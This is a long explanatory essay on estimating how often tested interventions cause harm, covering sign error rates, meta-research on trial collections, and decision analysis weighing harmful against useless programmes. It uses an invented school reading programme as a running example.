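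With 10,000 pupils in each trial, the standard error is 0.02 and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.102, barely more than that of the true effects. The threshold for significant harm moves to −0.039, and 19% of estimates are below it.

| Trial size | Significantly harmful | Null | Significantly beneficial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 pupils | 4% | 81% | 15% |
| 10,000 pupils | 19% | 27% | 54% |
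| Unlimited | 31% | 0% | 69% |

The programmes are the same in all three rows. A reviewer who saw only the small trials would report that harm is rare and most programmes do nothing, while one who saw only the large trials would report that one programme in five does harm. The first row roughly resembles the medical tallies and the second is closer to Microsoft's, so part of the gap between medicine and websites could come from sample size.

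The share also depends on how large a loss must be to count as harm. If only losses of more than 0.05 count, 16% of the programmes are harmful, because that threshold is one standard deviation below the average effect. The share falls to 7% if only losses of more than 0.10 count. About half of the programmes that do any harm therefore cause losses of 0.05 or less, which many people would call negligible, although a loss of 0.04 standard deviations for every pupil in a country might be worth worrying about.

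### Working back to the true effects

Statisticians have to infer true effects from the results, often using P values. If a true effect is exactly zero, all P values between 0 and 1 are equally likely, so half of such tests should have a P value above 0.5. Real effects push P values towards zero. An analyst can therefore estimate the number of true nulls by doubling the count of results with P values above 0.5.

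The method can count small effects as zero. None of the invented school programmes has a true effect of exactly zero. Yet in the trials with 400 pupils, about 35% of the P values would be above 0.5, and the method would estimate that 69% of the programmes have no effect. In the trials with 10,000 pupils, the estimate would fall to 19%. So an estimate of 70% true nulls, like the one for the commercial testing platform, may largely reflect effects too small for the experiments to distinguish from zero.

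A statistician has to assume a shape for the distribution to estimate how many effects are harmful. Two extreme assumptions give very different estimates for the crime prevention tally.

Suppose every programme either has no effect or has one large enough that a trial is certain to detect it. A programme with no effect gives a null result 95% of the time, so 60.6% null results imply that about 64% of programmes do nothing. Of those, 2.5% will appear harmful by chance, or 1.6% of all programmes. Subtracting this from the 3.4% of results that showed harm leaves about 2% of programmes that truly do harm.

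Suppose instead that the effects vary smoothly, as in the school example. In the crime tally, the ratio of the estimate to its standard error was below −1.96 for 3.4% of results and above +1.96 for 36%. The only normal distribution that fits both figures has a mean of 1.32 and a standard deviation of 1.80. Sampling error alone contributes a standard deviation of 1, so the true ratios must have a standard deviation of √(1.80² − 1), or 1.49. Zero is then 0.88 standard deviations below the mean, so about 19% of programmes would do harm.

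Applying the same two calculations to the other tallies gives the following:

| Tally | Significantly worse | Null | Truly worse, if effects are zero or large | Truly worse, if effects vary smoothly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crime prevention | 3% | 61% | 2% | 19% |
| US cancer trials | 7% | 66% | 5% | 30% |
| UK trials | 5% | 76% | 3% | 30% |
| Very large trials | 7% | 66% | 5% | 30% |
| Microsoft | 33% | 33% | 32% | 50% |

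These figures are rough. The UK row depends on only four harmful results, and the Microsoft row on a rounded estimate from a few dozen experiments. In the medical rows, "worse" means worse than the comparator, which was usually another treatment. Even so, except at Microsoft, the estimates depend more on the assumption chosen than on the field. The crime prevention results are about equally consistent with one programme in 50 doing harm and with nearly one in five doing so.

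### Is the true effect ever exactly zero?

Some interventions probably have no effect at all. Users may not notice a slightly different shade of blue, and a programme that nobody attends can't change pupils' scores. For these, a spike at exactly zero is a sensible assumption. It is less convincing for a drug that is active in the body or a boot camp that takes up most of someone's time for months, because these are likely to change the average outcome at least slightly, in one direction or the other.

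Larger trials can help settle this. If many true effects are exactly zero, the share of null results should level off as trials grow, because 95% of trials of interventions with no effect will come out null whatever their size. If the effects vary smoothly, the share should keep falling, as it does in the school example. On the face of it, the very large trials support the idea that many effects are exactly zero, since 66% of them were null, the same share as in the US cancer trials.

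But huge trials test different things from smaller ones. Investigators usually need tens of thousands of participants because they expect a small effect or because the outcome, such as death, is uncommon. A very large trial of a small effect can have no more power than a modest trial of a big one. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* also found that the very large trials tended to have less favourable results than the smaller trials that preceded them, so their true effects may well have been smaller than expected.

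Some effects are probably at or very near zero, with the rest spread out on both sides. The share of harmful interventions would then fall between the figures in the last two columns of the table. The smooth version seems more accurate for most treatments and social programmes, but its figures are high partly because it counts very slight harms. The share that do substantial harm is probably well below 30%.

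### Who chooses what to test

All these figures describe interventions that somebody decided to test, and that decision is far from random. Doctors are supposed to enrol patients in a trial only if there is real uncertainty about which treatment is better, a condition known as *equipoise*. If earlier evidence strongly favours a new drug, an ethics committee may refuse to let half of the patients go without it, and if the evidence is strongly against the drug, nobody will propose the trial. The treatments that get tested are therefore ones that experts disagreed about.

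Djulbegovic and colleagues think this explains why the results are so evenly balanced. It would also explain why the success rate hardly changed over five decades in which medicine improved enormously, because the established treatments that new ones were tested against were improving too. They regard the near-even split as good news because, they argue, most patients would refuse random assignment if researchers could predict the better treatment 80% of the time.

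A rate that depends on equipoise can't be applied to treatments that doctors adopt without a trial. Those might be safer, if doctors skip trials only when the benefit is obvious, or more dangerous, if they rely on enthusiasm instead of evidence. Funding also matters. In an earlier count of published trials, new treatments did better in 56% of trials funded by governments or charities and 74% of those funded by companies. Companies may choose better candidates, or they may choose weaker comparators and leave their failures unpublished. Djulbegovic's 743 trials were all publicly funded and make up less than 1% of all randomised trials.

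Selection can work in the opposite direction in crime prevention. Officials may abandon a programme whose first evaluation goes badly, before it has the several evaluations that a systematic review usually needs. Reviewed programmes would then be safer than average. But Scared Straight accumulated seven studies even though every one leaned towards harm, so officials don't always react to bad results.

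Rates of harm can vary as much within a field as between fields. The overall rate of 3.4% includes both mentoring and Scared Straight, a scheme in which prisoners frighten teenagers. Two of the seven Scared Straight studies found significant harm, but none of the mentoring studies did. A city should start with an estimate of the risk much higher than 3.4% for a scheme like Scared Straight, and could reasonably start with a lower one for mentoring. The school district would learn more from a few good trials of other after-school reading programmes than from any of these tallies.

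## When a harmful trial result can be believed

Suppose pupils in the reading programme had scored 5 points below the others in the school district's 100-pupil trial. With a standard error of 2 points, the 95% interval would run from −8.9 to −1.1 and the P value would be 0.012. That is a harmful result, but the programme could still have no effect or even help slightly if chance had put more of the weaker readers in it. A district that cancelled the programme and warned other schools against it might be mistaking a harmless programme for a harmful one.

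### How often a significant result has the wrong sign

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, give a formula for the *sign error rate*, the share of significant results that have the wrong sign. This rate depends only on the signal-to-noise ratio *r*, which is the true effect divided by the standard error.

Suppose the true effect is a benefit, so *r* is positive. Let Φ(*x*) be the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*.

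- The chance of a significantly harmful result is Φ(−1.96 − *r*).
- The chance of a significantly beneficial result is 1 − Φ(1.96 − *r*).
- The power is the sum of the two.
- The sign error rate is the chance of a significantly harmful result divided by the power.

When *r* is 0.5, the chance of significant harm is Φ(−2.46), or 0.7%, and the chance of significant benefit is 1 − Φ(1.46), or 7.2%. The power is therefore 7.9%, and about 9% of significant results have the wrong sign. The last column below shows the average size of a significant estimate, ignoring its sign, as a multiple of the true effect's size.

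| Signal-to-noise ratio | Power | Sign error rate | Exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 6% | 24% | 9.4 times |
| 0.5 | 8% | 9% | 4.8 times |
| 1 | 17% | 1% | 2.5 times |
| 2 | 52% | 0.007% | 1.4 times |
| 2.8 | 80% | 0.0001% | 1.1 times |

Sign errors become a serious problem only when power is below about 10%, while exaggeration is already a problem below 50%. In Gelman and Carlin's main example, a survey of 2,972 people, the first-born children of the most attractive parents were 8 percentage points more likely to be girls than those of other parents (P = 0.015). Other research on births suggests that any true difference would be well under 1 point. If it were 0.3 points, about 40% of significant results from a survey this size would have the wrong sign, and significant results would overstate the size of the difference 25-fold on average.

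The formula depends on the true effect, which nobody knows. Gelman and Carlin recommend using a plausible range for it from outside the study, because a significant estimate from a small study is almost always too big. If programmes like the district's typically add half a point, the signal-to-noise ratio in the 100-pupil trial is 0.25, and about a quarter of significant results would have the wrong sign.

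### Sixteen collections of results

Across large collections of studies, significant results nearly always have the right sign. Van Zwet, Gelman and colleagues (2023), in *A New Look at P Values for Randomized Clinical Trials*, estimate that only 2% of significant results in 23,551 Cochrane trials have the wrong sign, or 5% for P values between 0.01 and 0.05. Even the null results have the right sign 71% of the time.

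These error rates are low for trials with a median power of 13% because the trials most prone to sign errors seldom produce significant results. A quarter of the trials have a signal-to-noise ratio below about 0.37. At that ratio, 15% of significant results have the wrong sign, but only 7% of trials reach significance.

Van Zwet, Gelman and Więcek (2026), in *A Statistical Case for Qualified Scientific Optimism*, extend the analysis to 16 collections with about 180,000 studies in medicine, education, economics, psychology, ecology and other fields. As in the earlier Cochrane analyses, they divide each estimate by its standard error to get a z-value. They fit a mixture of four normal distributions, centred on zero, to the z-values, adjusting for unpublished null results. They then remove the random error, which has a variance of 1, to estimate how the signal-to-noise ratios vary.

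The calculation is easy to follow with a single normal distribution. If z-values had a standard deviation of 2, the signal-to-noise ratios would have a standard deviation of √(2² − 1), or about 1.73. A result at the threshold, z = 1.96, would then have the right sign with probability Φ(1.96 × 1.73/2), or about 96%.

In the 16 collections, significant results have the right sign 96% to almost 100% of the time. For results exactly at the significance threshold, the range is 81% to 97%, with Cochrane trials at 90% and US education studies at 88%. (The paper's text puts the lower end at 85%, but its results include 81% for a set of psychology meta-analyses.) An exact repeat of a study with a threshold result would be significant in the same direction only 30% to 44% of the time, so a failure to replicate is weak evidence that the original had the wrong sign.

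The word "qualified" in the title refers mainly to selective reporting. In the six collections meant to represent whole fields, a null result was only 8% to 56% as likely to appear as a significant one. Under the paper's model, hiding null results makes a field look more successful but doesn't change how far to trust a published result with a given z-value. Trying several analyses and reporting the one that reaches significance does change how far to trust the result, and the model doesn't correct for this practice. Van Zwet and colleagues say their optimism doesn't extend to studies that readers have good reason to distrust, such as those involving paper mills or fraud. For a new, preregistered study with a z-value between 2 and 3, they expect roughly a 90% chance of the right sign.

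The data also leave out much of the evidence on harm. They include only the first comparison and outcome from each Cochrane review, and only if that outcome concerned whether the treatment worked. They exclude outcomes that appeared to concern safety, as well as subgroup results from the education studies. The 96% figure therefore can't be applied to an unexpected side effect or to a loss in one group of pupils.

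### Harm needs stronger evidence if most interventions help

Both analyses use distributions that are symmetric around zero, so before any data are collected they treat a loss as being as likely as an equally large gain. In the 2023 analysis, van Zwet and colleagues used only the size of each z-value because they didn't know which direction favoured the patient in a given trial. Their 2% is therefore an average over harmful and beneficial results.

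Van Zwet and Goodman (2022), in *How large should the next study be?*, let the centre of the distribution move and found that Cochrane z-values are shifted slightly towards benefit. They still ignored the sign when calculating how far to trust a result, because a negative z-value doesn't mean benefit in every trial. They put the chance that a result has the right sign at 93% when P is 0.05 and 99% when P is 0.005.

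The symmetry is reasonable for trials of new treatments against established ones, where about half of the new treatments do worse. It is less suitable for programmes that mostly help a little. The true effects of the invented school programmes average +0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.10. In a trial with 400 pupils, the standard error is also 0.10, so the best guess of a programme's true effect is halfway between its estimated effect and the average of +0.05.

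- For an estimate of −0.20, the best guess is −0.075, with a remaining standard deviation of 0.071. Zero is 1.06 standard deviations above that, so the programme does harm with probability 86%.
- For an estimate of +0.20, the best guess is +0.125. Zero is 1.77 standard deviations below that, so the programme helps with probability 96%.

If the average effect were zero, both probabilities would be 92%. The two estimates are equally far from zero and have the same P value, but the harmful one is more than three times as likely to have the wrong sign. To be 95% sure of harm, the district would need an estimate 2.8 standard errors below zero, with a P value of about 0.005. To be equally sure of a benefit, it would need an estimate only 1.8 standard errors above zero, which isn't statistically significant.

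Among the significant results from these invented trials, 98% of the beneficial ones and 91% of the harmful ones would have the right sign. The average across all of them would be 97%, the same as the estimate for Cochrane. This average hides the lower figure for harmful results because beneficial results are much more common.

The district's estimate of −5 points equals −0.5 standard deviations of the test score, with a standard error of 0.20. Under the same assumptions, there is a 75% probability that the programme does harm, and the best guess of the loss is 0.6 points rather than 5. The district might reasonably stop the programme on that evidence, but it shouldn't tell other schools that the programme lowers pupils' scores by 5 points.

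In more precise trials, the assumed average matters much less. With 10,000 pupils and a standard error of 0.02, a result two standard errors from zero has a 97% chance of having the right sign if it is harmful and a 98% chance if it is beneficial. The assumed average can also make a harmful result easier to believe. If similar programmes had an average effect of −0.05, as might be true of schemes like Scared Straight, there would be a 96% chance that a programme with an estimated effect of −0.20 was harmful.

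### Education trials that looked promising

*Quantifying “Promising Trials Bias” in Randomized Controlled Trials in Education* (Sims and colleagues, 2022) applied Gelman and Carlin's method to 22 English trials that the Education Endowment Foundation, which funds tests of school programmes, had judged promising. The method needs an assumed true effect for each programme, and the researchers tried three sources for it.

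| Source of the assumed effect | Average sign error rate | Average exaggeration |
|---|---|---|
| Studies of similar programmes (available for 8 of the 22) | 1% | 1.5 times |
| Typical effects in 750 education trials | 7% | 3.1 times |
| Average effects in US government trials | 16% | 5.6 times |

Sims and colleagues say the US government trials are arguably the best guide because their sponsor publishes all results. With those trials as the guide, half of the 22 trials had a sign error rate above 20%. The rates are higher partly because the foundation seemed to accept P values up to about 0.11, and they fall at the usual threshold of 0.05.

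Sims and colleagues conclude that a promising programme is unlikely to be harmful. The sign error rate doesn't quite show that, because it measures how often a helpful programme would produce a significant result in the wrong direction. It equals the probability that a promising programme does harm only if a loss of the assumed size was as likely as a gain before the trial. If most school programmes help, a promising programme is less likely to be harmful than the table suggests, and a loss found in a trial is more likely to be an error.

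### Many outcomes and many subgroups

The formula also assumes one planned test. Suppose a drug truly worsens one of 20 outcomes, the trial has a 50% chance of detecting that harm, and the drug has no effect on the other 19. The trial would produce, on average, 0.5 true harmful results and 19 × 0.025, or 0.475, false ones. A harmful result picked from the 20 outcomes would be almost as likely to be false as true.

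The standard correction is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, which here means requiring a P value below 0.0025. This makes false alarms rare, but it also lowers the chance of detecting the real harm from 50% to 14%. This is another reason to name a few plausible harms in advance. The other outcomes can still suggest possible harms to test in later trials.

Dividing pupils into subgroups causes a similar problem. Suppose a programme adds exactly 1 point to every pupil's score, and a district's trial of 1,600 pupils has a signal-to-noise ratio of 2. If the district splits the results into 16 subgroups of 100, the ratio in each is only 0.5. On average, five of the 16 subgroups would show a loss, and there is an 11% chance that at least one of these losses would be statistically significant. A newspaper could then report that the programme harms left-handed boys, for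 example, even though it raised all of their scores.

### Objections to sign error rates

The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack rejects the claim that ordinary significance testing ignores sign errors. In *Gelman's Type-S Error* (2026), on his blog Replication Index, he points out that a two-sided test at the 5% level amounts to two one-sided tests at 2.5%, one for benefit and one for harm. Such a test therefore already limits sign errors, and high power nearly eliminates them. Gelman replied that he saw no errors in his work and that he and Schimmack prefer different methods.

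Schimmack is right that power is the remedy, as the first table shows. But the 2.5% limit is a share of all trials of interventions with no benefit. The share of *harmful results* that are wrong can exceed 2.5%, and it depends on how many of the interventions tested are truly harmful.

In an earlier post, *Are 2% Sign-Errors in Clinical Trials a Statistical Crisis in Science?* (2024), Schimmack objects that sign error rates leave out interventions with no effect. He simulated trials in which five out of six effects were close to zero, and 24% of the significant results had the wrong sign. When he rounded the tiny effects to zero, the sign error rate fell to 0.4%, but 53% of the significant results became false positives.

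He also fitted a different model to the Cochrane data, one that puts 57% of its weight on effects of exactly zero. It fits as well as van Zwet's and implies that 10% of significant results are false. He puts the worst case at 14%. A commenter who calls the original model "my model" replied that that model allows for exact zeros but the data didn't favour them. The commenter added that it makes no sense to compare the 2% with the 14% because they measure different things.

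Someone deciding whether to believe a harmful result should consider both rates, although they measure different things. False results from interventions that have no effect split evenly between benefit and harm, so they make up a larger share of whichever kind of result is rarer. In the crime prevention tally, chance could account for about 10 of the 22 harmful results and about 10 of the 232 beneficial ones.

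Daniël Lakens, a psychologist who writes about research methods, calls the idea of a sign error conceptually incoherent. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as a “rhetorical tool”*, argues that it merely removes the value of exactly zero from the possible effects, which changes none of the probabilities. In a reply below the post, Gelman says he still recommends the calculations, particularly where researchers select results for significance, but seldom uses them himself because he seldom selects results that way.

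Lakens and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Type S and Type M Errors* (2026) that a sceptic can always make an unwelcome result look unreliable by assuming that the true effect is tiny. A manufacturer could use the same assumption to dismiss evidence that its product does harm. They propose instead choosing the smallest effect that matters and testing whether the true effect is larger, while controlling the error rate.

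This sets a higher bar for claims of harm, which is useful. In the 400-pupil trials, showing a loss of more than 0.10 at the 2.5% level would require an estimate below −0.296. At −0.296, there is a 96% probability that the programme does harm, but only a 63% probability that the loss exceeds 0.10, because large losses are rare among these programmes. Readers therefore still need to know the effects of similar programmes, even when the test controls the error rate.

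### What would confirm a harm

Another trial is the most direct check, but requiring a second significant result is often too strict. Van Zwet and Goodman estimate that an exact repeat of a Cochrane trial with a P value of 0.05 has only a 29% chance of reaching significance in the same direction. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 16 times as many participants, and few ethics committees would approve a trial that much larger to confirm that a treatment is harmful. If the original P value were 0.005, an 80% chance would take 3.6 times as many participants.

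Smaller trials can still help if researchers combine the estimates. Suppose they run a second 400-pupil trial of the programme that scored −0.20, and this time estimate an effect of −0.10, one standard error below zero. That result raises the probability of harm from 86% to 93%, even though people might call it a failed replication.

A dose-response pattern, in which more of the intervention does more damage, is also good evidence if researchers assign the doses at random. If pupils choose how many sessions to attend, the weakest readers may attend the most, and the programme will look worse at higher doses even if it has no effect.

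A known mechanism makes harm more plausible before the trial starts. For example, taking an hour a week from mathematics is an obvious way to lower mathematics scores. Explanations devised after seeing the result deserve less weight, because people can easily find one for almost any result. Even a mechanism proposed in advance can mislead, as it did when people expected heart-rhythm drugs to be beneficial.

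Agreement across outcomes is most persuasive when the outcomes could easily have differed. Deaths within two weeks and deaths within six months include many of the same patients, so an increase in both is not much stronger evidence of harm than an increase in one. The increases in lung cancer and deaths in CARET, a beta-carotene trial, also overlap because some of the deaths were from lung cancer.

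The case against beta-carotene is stronger because two trials found the same harm. Judging by their confidence intervals, the Finnish and American trials each had a P value of about 0.02 for lung cancer, so neither was conclusive alone. If the supplements had no effect, the chance that both trials would find significantly more lung cancer is about 1 in 1,600. The Finnish trial also linked vitamin E to fatal bleeding in the brain, but this was one of several outcomes in a single trial. That evidence alone was a reason to check other vitamin E trials before concluding that the vitamin causes strokes.

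## What a wasted effort costs and what a harmful one costs

Funders usually have to decide about an intervention before anyone has confirmed whether it helps or harms. They can still compare their options if they are willing to put rough numbers on the possible outcomes. Suppose an intervention gains *B* if it helps, loses *H* if it harms and costs *c* either way. The cost includes whatever the money and staff time would have achieved in their next-best use. The expected value, or the average result over many such decisions, is:

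expected value = p(benefit) × *B* − p(harm) × *H* − *c*

Suppose the school district thinks its reading programme has a 30% chance of helping, a 50% chance of doing nothing and a 20% chance of doing harm. *B* and *H* are both 10 and *c* is 1, in any common unit.

| Outcome | Probability | Net result | Probability × result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 0.3 | +9 | +2.7 |
| Does nothing | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |
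| Harms | 0.2 | −11 | −2.2 |

The last column adds up to zero, so on these numbers the district has no reason to run the programme.

Now suppose the district knows only that 70% of such programmes fail. If all the failures do nothing, the expected value is 3 − 1, or +2, and the district should go ahead, but if they all do harm, the expected value is 3 − 7 − 1, or −5, and it should not. The programme is worth running only if fewer than two-sevenths of the failures are harmful, so the district can't decide from a failure rate that combines the two kinds, as the counts of medical reversals do.

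### What it is worth to find out first

If the district could learn the true effect before deciding, it would run the programme only if it helped, for an expected value of 0.3 × 9, or 2.7. Without the information, the expected value is zero, so the information is worth up to 2.7. If all the failures were nulls, the information would be worth only 0.7, because the district could expect to gain 2 by going ahead without it.

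This calculation is a simple *value of information* analysis, which health economists use to decide whether more research is worth its cost. *Value of information analysis for research decisions* (Fenwick, Steuten and Knies, 2020) explains that when a health system has a fixed budget, people lose health if it makes a wrong decision under uncertainty.

In the example, most of the value comes from detecting harm. A perfect test that identified only harmful programmes would be worth 2.2, compared with 0.5 for one that identified only useless programmes.

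Real trials are less informative. Suppose the gain of 10 corresponds to a 2-point rise in reading scores, the loss of 10 corresponds to a 2-point fall, and the district runs its 100-pupil trial before deciding. If the district adopts the programme only after a statistically significant benefit, the trial is worth 0.44, because this rule would miss 83% of helpful programmes. If it adopts the programme after any estimate above zero, the trial is worth 1.67.

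The estimate in that trial was +1, a null result. Combining it with the district's starting probabilities raises the chance of benefit to 34% and lowers the chance of harm to 8%. The expected value rises from zero to about +1.6, so the district should run the programme despite the null result. This conclusion depends on the starting probabilities, which are invented here and would be hard to estimate in practice.

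The right significance threshold therefore depends on how bad each mistake would be. Montazerhodjat and Lo (2015), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, used US data on the burden of each disease to calculate the threshold that minimises the expected harm from wrong drug approval decisions. The usual standard allows a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that doesn't work. For pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal and for which they assumed no existing therapy, the best threshold was 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was below 2.5%.

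### When nulls cost more than harms

A harmful programme always costs more than a useless one with the same price, because the district loses *H* as well as *c*. Nulls can cost more in total only if they are much more common. This happens when:

p(null) × *c* > p(harm) × (*H* + *c*)

Dividing both sides by p(harm) × *c* gives:

p(null) / p(harm) > *H*/*c* + 1

In the example, *H* is ten times *c*, so nulls would have to be more than 11 times as common as harms to cause the larger expected loss. They are only 2.5 times as common, and the expected losses are 0.5 from nulls and 2.2 from harms. On the lower estimate for crime prevention, nulls were about 32 times as common as harms, so they would cause the larger expected loss unless *H* was more than 31 times *c*.

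Nulls can also produce a larger expected loss than harms when *c* is large. Suppose the pupils leave school next summer, so there is time for only one programme, and missing the best alternative would raise *c* to 8. The expected loss is then 0.5 × 8 = 4 from nulls and 0.2 × 18 = 3.6 from harms. With the other numbers unchanged, the expected loss from nulls is larger whenever *c* is above about 6.7.

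But with *c* that high, the programme isn't worth running unless *B* is much larger than 10. If *c* is 8, *B* would have to exceed 33. Wasted effort is therefore the bigger worry mainly when people give up a good alternative for a small chance of something much better.

### Reversible harm and the value of waiting

So far we have assumed that the district sticks with its decision. Suppose instead that it can stop a programme that isn't helping, that the true effect becomes clear after one year, and that costs and gains build up evenly over ten. If the harm is reversible, meaning that it also builds up evenly and only while the programme runs, stopping after a year avoids nine-tenths of it. If it is irreversible, pupils suffer the whole loss at the start, and stopping saves only the remaining running costs.

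| Strategy | Reversible harm | Irreversible harm |
|---|---|---|
| Start now and never learn the effect | 0 | 0 |
| Start now and stop after a year unless it helps | +2.43 | +0.63 |
| Wait a year, then start only if it helps | +2.43 | +2.43 |

Waiting is worth 1.8 more than starting now if the harm is irreversible, but the two are equally good if it is reversible. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*.

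Waiting leaves pupils without a programme that may help them. If *B* were 20, waiting would be better than starting an irreversible programme only if the answer arrived within four years. Waiting is useless if nobody is collecting evidence in the meantime. A small trial is often a good compromise, since it exposes few people to the risk and still provides information.

How quickly people detect harm matters as much as whether they can stop it. The trial of heart-rhythm drugs found a large increase in deaths after an average of ten months. But doctors had given steroids for head injuries for more than 30 years before a trial was large enough to show the harm. Useless programmes can also run for a long time. If the district would discover reversible harm within about 2.3 years but let a useless programme run for all ten, it would lose more to useless programmes than to harmful ones.

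Information is worth more when an intervention reaches more people. Suppose the figures in the example are for one school and a conclusive trial costs 50. The information is worth 27 for ten schools, so the trial isn't worthwhile, but 270 for 100 schools, so it is. A national programme therefore needs better evidence than a local one, even if the chance of harm is the same.

Funders who back many interventions also need to consider whether the harms are correlated. Take ten programmes with the same probabilities as the example. If their effects are independent, the chance that all ten do harm is about one in ten million. If they all rely on the same assumption and succeed or fail together, there is a 20% chance that all ten do harm, for a total loss of 110. The expected value is zero in both cases, but the funder or the pupils may be unable to recover from a loss of 110.

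Heart-rhythm drugs were a portfolio of this kind. Doctors expected all of them to prevent deaths in the same way, but trials found more deaths with several of them. An advantage of correlation is that evidence about one intervention applies to the others. In the example with ten programmes that succeed or fail together, a conclusive trial of any one would be worth 27. The investigators who tested lorcainide, one of the heart-rhythm drugs, could have warned early about the others if they had published their results promptly.

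### Should harm count for more than a missed benefit?

The calculations above treat a loss of 10 as being as bad as a missed gain of 10. Many people think harm should count for more, as in the doctors' maxim "first, do no harm". In the formula, this means multiplying *H* by a weight *w* greater than 1. The expected value in the example becomes 2 − 2*w*, so any extra weight on harm is enough to reject the programme. If *B* were 20, the programme would still be worth running until *w* reached 2.5.

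*Policy Learning with Asymmetric Counterfactual Utilities* (Ben-Michael, Imai and Jiang, 2022) applies such a weight to individual patients. Its example is right heart catheterisation, a diagnostic procedure in which doctors pass a thin tube into the artery that supplies the lungs. Data on 5,735 intensive-care patients suggest that the procedure raises the risk of death within 30 days by about 4.5 percentage points on average, although it may save some patients. Patients were not randomly assigned to the procedure, so this estimate depends on adjusting for differences between those who had it and those who did not.

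Ben-Michael and colleagues looked for rules that would limit the worst possible loss. When they gave equal weight to causing a death and failing to prevent one, one of their simpler rules was to use the catheter only for patients whose estimated chance of surviving two months was below 50% and who had no do-not-resuscitate order. As they increased the weight on causing a death, the rule selected fewer patients and eventually none.

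With a more detailed set of rules, the equal-weight rule could harm up to 6% of patients and withhold a useful procedure from just over 18%. A rule that almost never used the catheter would harm hardly anyone, but it could fail to help up to 25%, and expected mortality was higher than under the equal-weight rule. Giving extra weight to harm can therefore raise overall mortality.

People who prefer expected value object to giving harm extra weight. Sarvet and Stensrud point out that withholding a treatment that would kill one patient and giving a treatment that would save another both appear to save one life. The extra weight makes the first decision count for more only because it avoids an act that kills. They also argue that the usual test in medical ethics is whether a doctor met a "standard of due care". A doctor can meet it by choosing either of two treatments with the same average result,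 even though some patients would have done better on the other.

*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defends the intuition behind "first, do no harm" with an example of two treatments that have the same average effect. One harms nobody, and the other harms 10% of patients but saves enough others to offset the harm. Many people would prefer the first treatment, but comparing average outcomes gives no reason to choose it over the second.

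Counting the people harmed causes trouble when there are more than two options, however. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, imagine three ways to manage latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease:

- With no treatment, one-sixth of patients die within a year and the rest stay as they are.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
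- With weak antibiotics, one-sixth are cured without side effects and the rest develop a less resistant form.

At least half of patients do better on strong antibiotics than on no treatment, and at least half do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better on no treatment than on weak antibiotics. A doctor who switched whenever a treatment helped at least as many people as it harmed would end up prescribing weak antibiotics, which leave most patients worse off than no treatment.

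The rule can rank treatments in a circle because it counts a death avoided and a side effect avoided as one benefit each. Ranking by expected value avoids this by giving each treatment a single score, but someone still has to decide how bad each outcome is. Sawant and Stensrud show that strong antibiotics rank first on one reasonable-looking scale and no treatment ranks first on another.

Philosophers have a broader version of the same dispute, over whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a pair of cases by James Rachels. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones plans to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Rachels thinks Jones behaves as badly as Smith, and concludes that killing is no worse in itself than letting die. Frances Kamm replies that the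 two cases may differ. She argues that if killing one of the men would bring the boy back to life, it would be permissible to kill Smith but not Jones. She uses another case against Derek Parfit, who argued that we have no reason to leave a threat on its course just because it is already heading for one group of people. In her case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and a bystander could turn it towards five others. If killing and letting die were equivalent, it wouldn't matter whether the bystander turned the trolley, but doing so seems clearly wrong.

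Some of these intuitions may come from how a choice is worded. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the description said that one plan would certainly save 200 people, 72% preferred it to a gamble, but only 22% chose the same plan when the description said that 400 would die. Kamm answers that the distinction survives even when everyone faces a loss. It still seems wrong to run over one healthy person to get five others to hospital in time for a life-saving antidote.

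MacAskill and Mogensen (2019), in *The Paralysis Argument*, argue that giving harms more weight than benefits has absurd consequences. They imagine dice that pay a dollar to anyone who rolls them and are about as likely to save a life as to end one. Most people who give harm extra weight would refuse to roll. But ordinary acts are similar gambles. A drive to the supermarket slightly changes the traffic, which changes when other people conceive children and therefore who is born. Over the generations, some of those people will cause fatal accidents and others will prevent them. If the harms count for more than the benefits, people should do as little as possible.

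In one reply, the philosopher Charlotte Unruh considers whether an act increases anyone's risk of harm, judged in advance. On that view, a shopping trip is probably acceptable, because nobody can name a person whose risk it increases. The same reasoning would not apply to the reading programme, because it exposes every participating pupil to a 20% chance of harm.

Caution can also backfire when many funders share it. Suppose 1,000 funders each choose between a safe programme that gains 1 and a risky one with a 60% chance of gaining 10 and a 40% chance of losing 10. A funder who dreads doing harm may choose the safe programme. If all of them do, the total gain is 1,000. If they all choose risky programmes with independent effects, the expected total is 2,000, and the chance of a total below 1,000 is less than one in a thousand. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues,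 2022) argues that people who are averse to risk in the difference they personally make can defeat their shared aims in this way. The argument is weaker when the risks are correlated, because gains in some programmes are then less likely to offset losses in others.

Some of the reasons people give for "do no harm" are losses that *H* should already include. A harmful school programme may reduce parents' trust in the district, and it may do damage that nobody measured. If *H* includes these losses, adding a large weight for the same reasons would count them twice. A smaller weight is easier to defend when the people at risk did not choose the intervention, as with compulsory lessons. The smaller weight will change the decision only when the expected benefit is close to the expected harm and cost.

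### Responding to a null or harmful trial

Axford and colleagues wrote their guidance because they found plenty of advice on developing and testing interventions but almost none on what to do after a disappointing trial. They offer the same three options (continue, stop or adapt) whether the trial found no effect or found harm, but the formula suggests treating the two cases differently.

After an informative null, the loss from continuing is *c* and little else. If the programme is cheap and people like it, a district could reasonably keep it running while trying to improve it. England's Family Nurse Partnership, which sends nurses to visit first-time teenage mothers, rapidly tested changes to its programme after a disappointing trial. After a credible harmful result, the loss from continuing also includes *H*, so the district should stop first and treat any redesigned version as a new intervention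 that needs its own trial.

An uninformative null result should change the decision less. Axford and colleagues note that two family therapies kept the highest rating in a British guide to early intervention despite null trials in the UK, because most of the other studies were favourable. Keeping the rating is sensible if the earlier studies were sound and took place in similar conditions.

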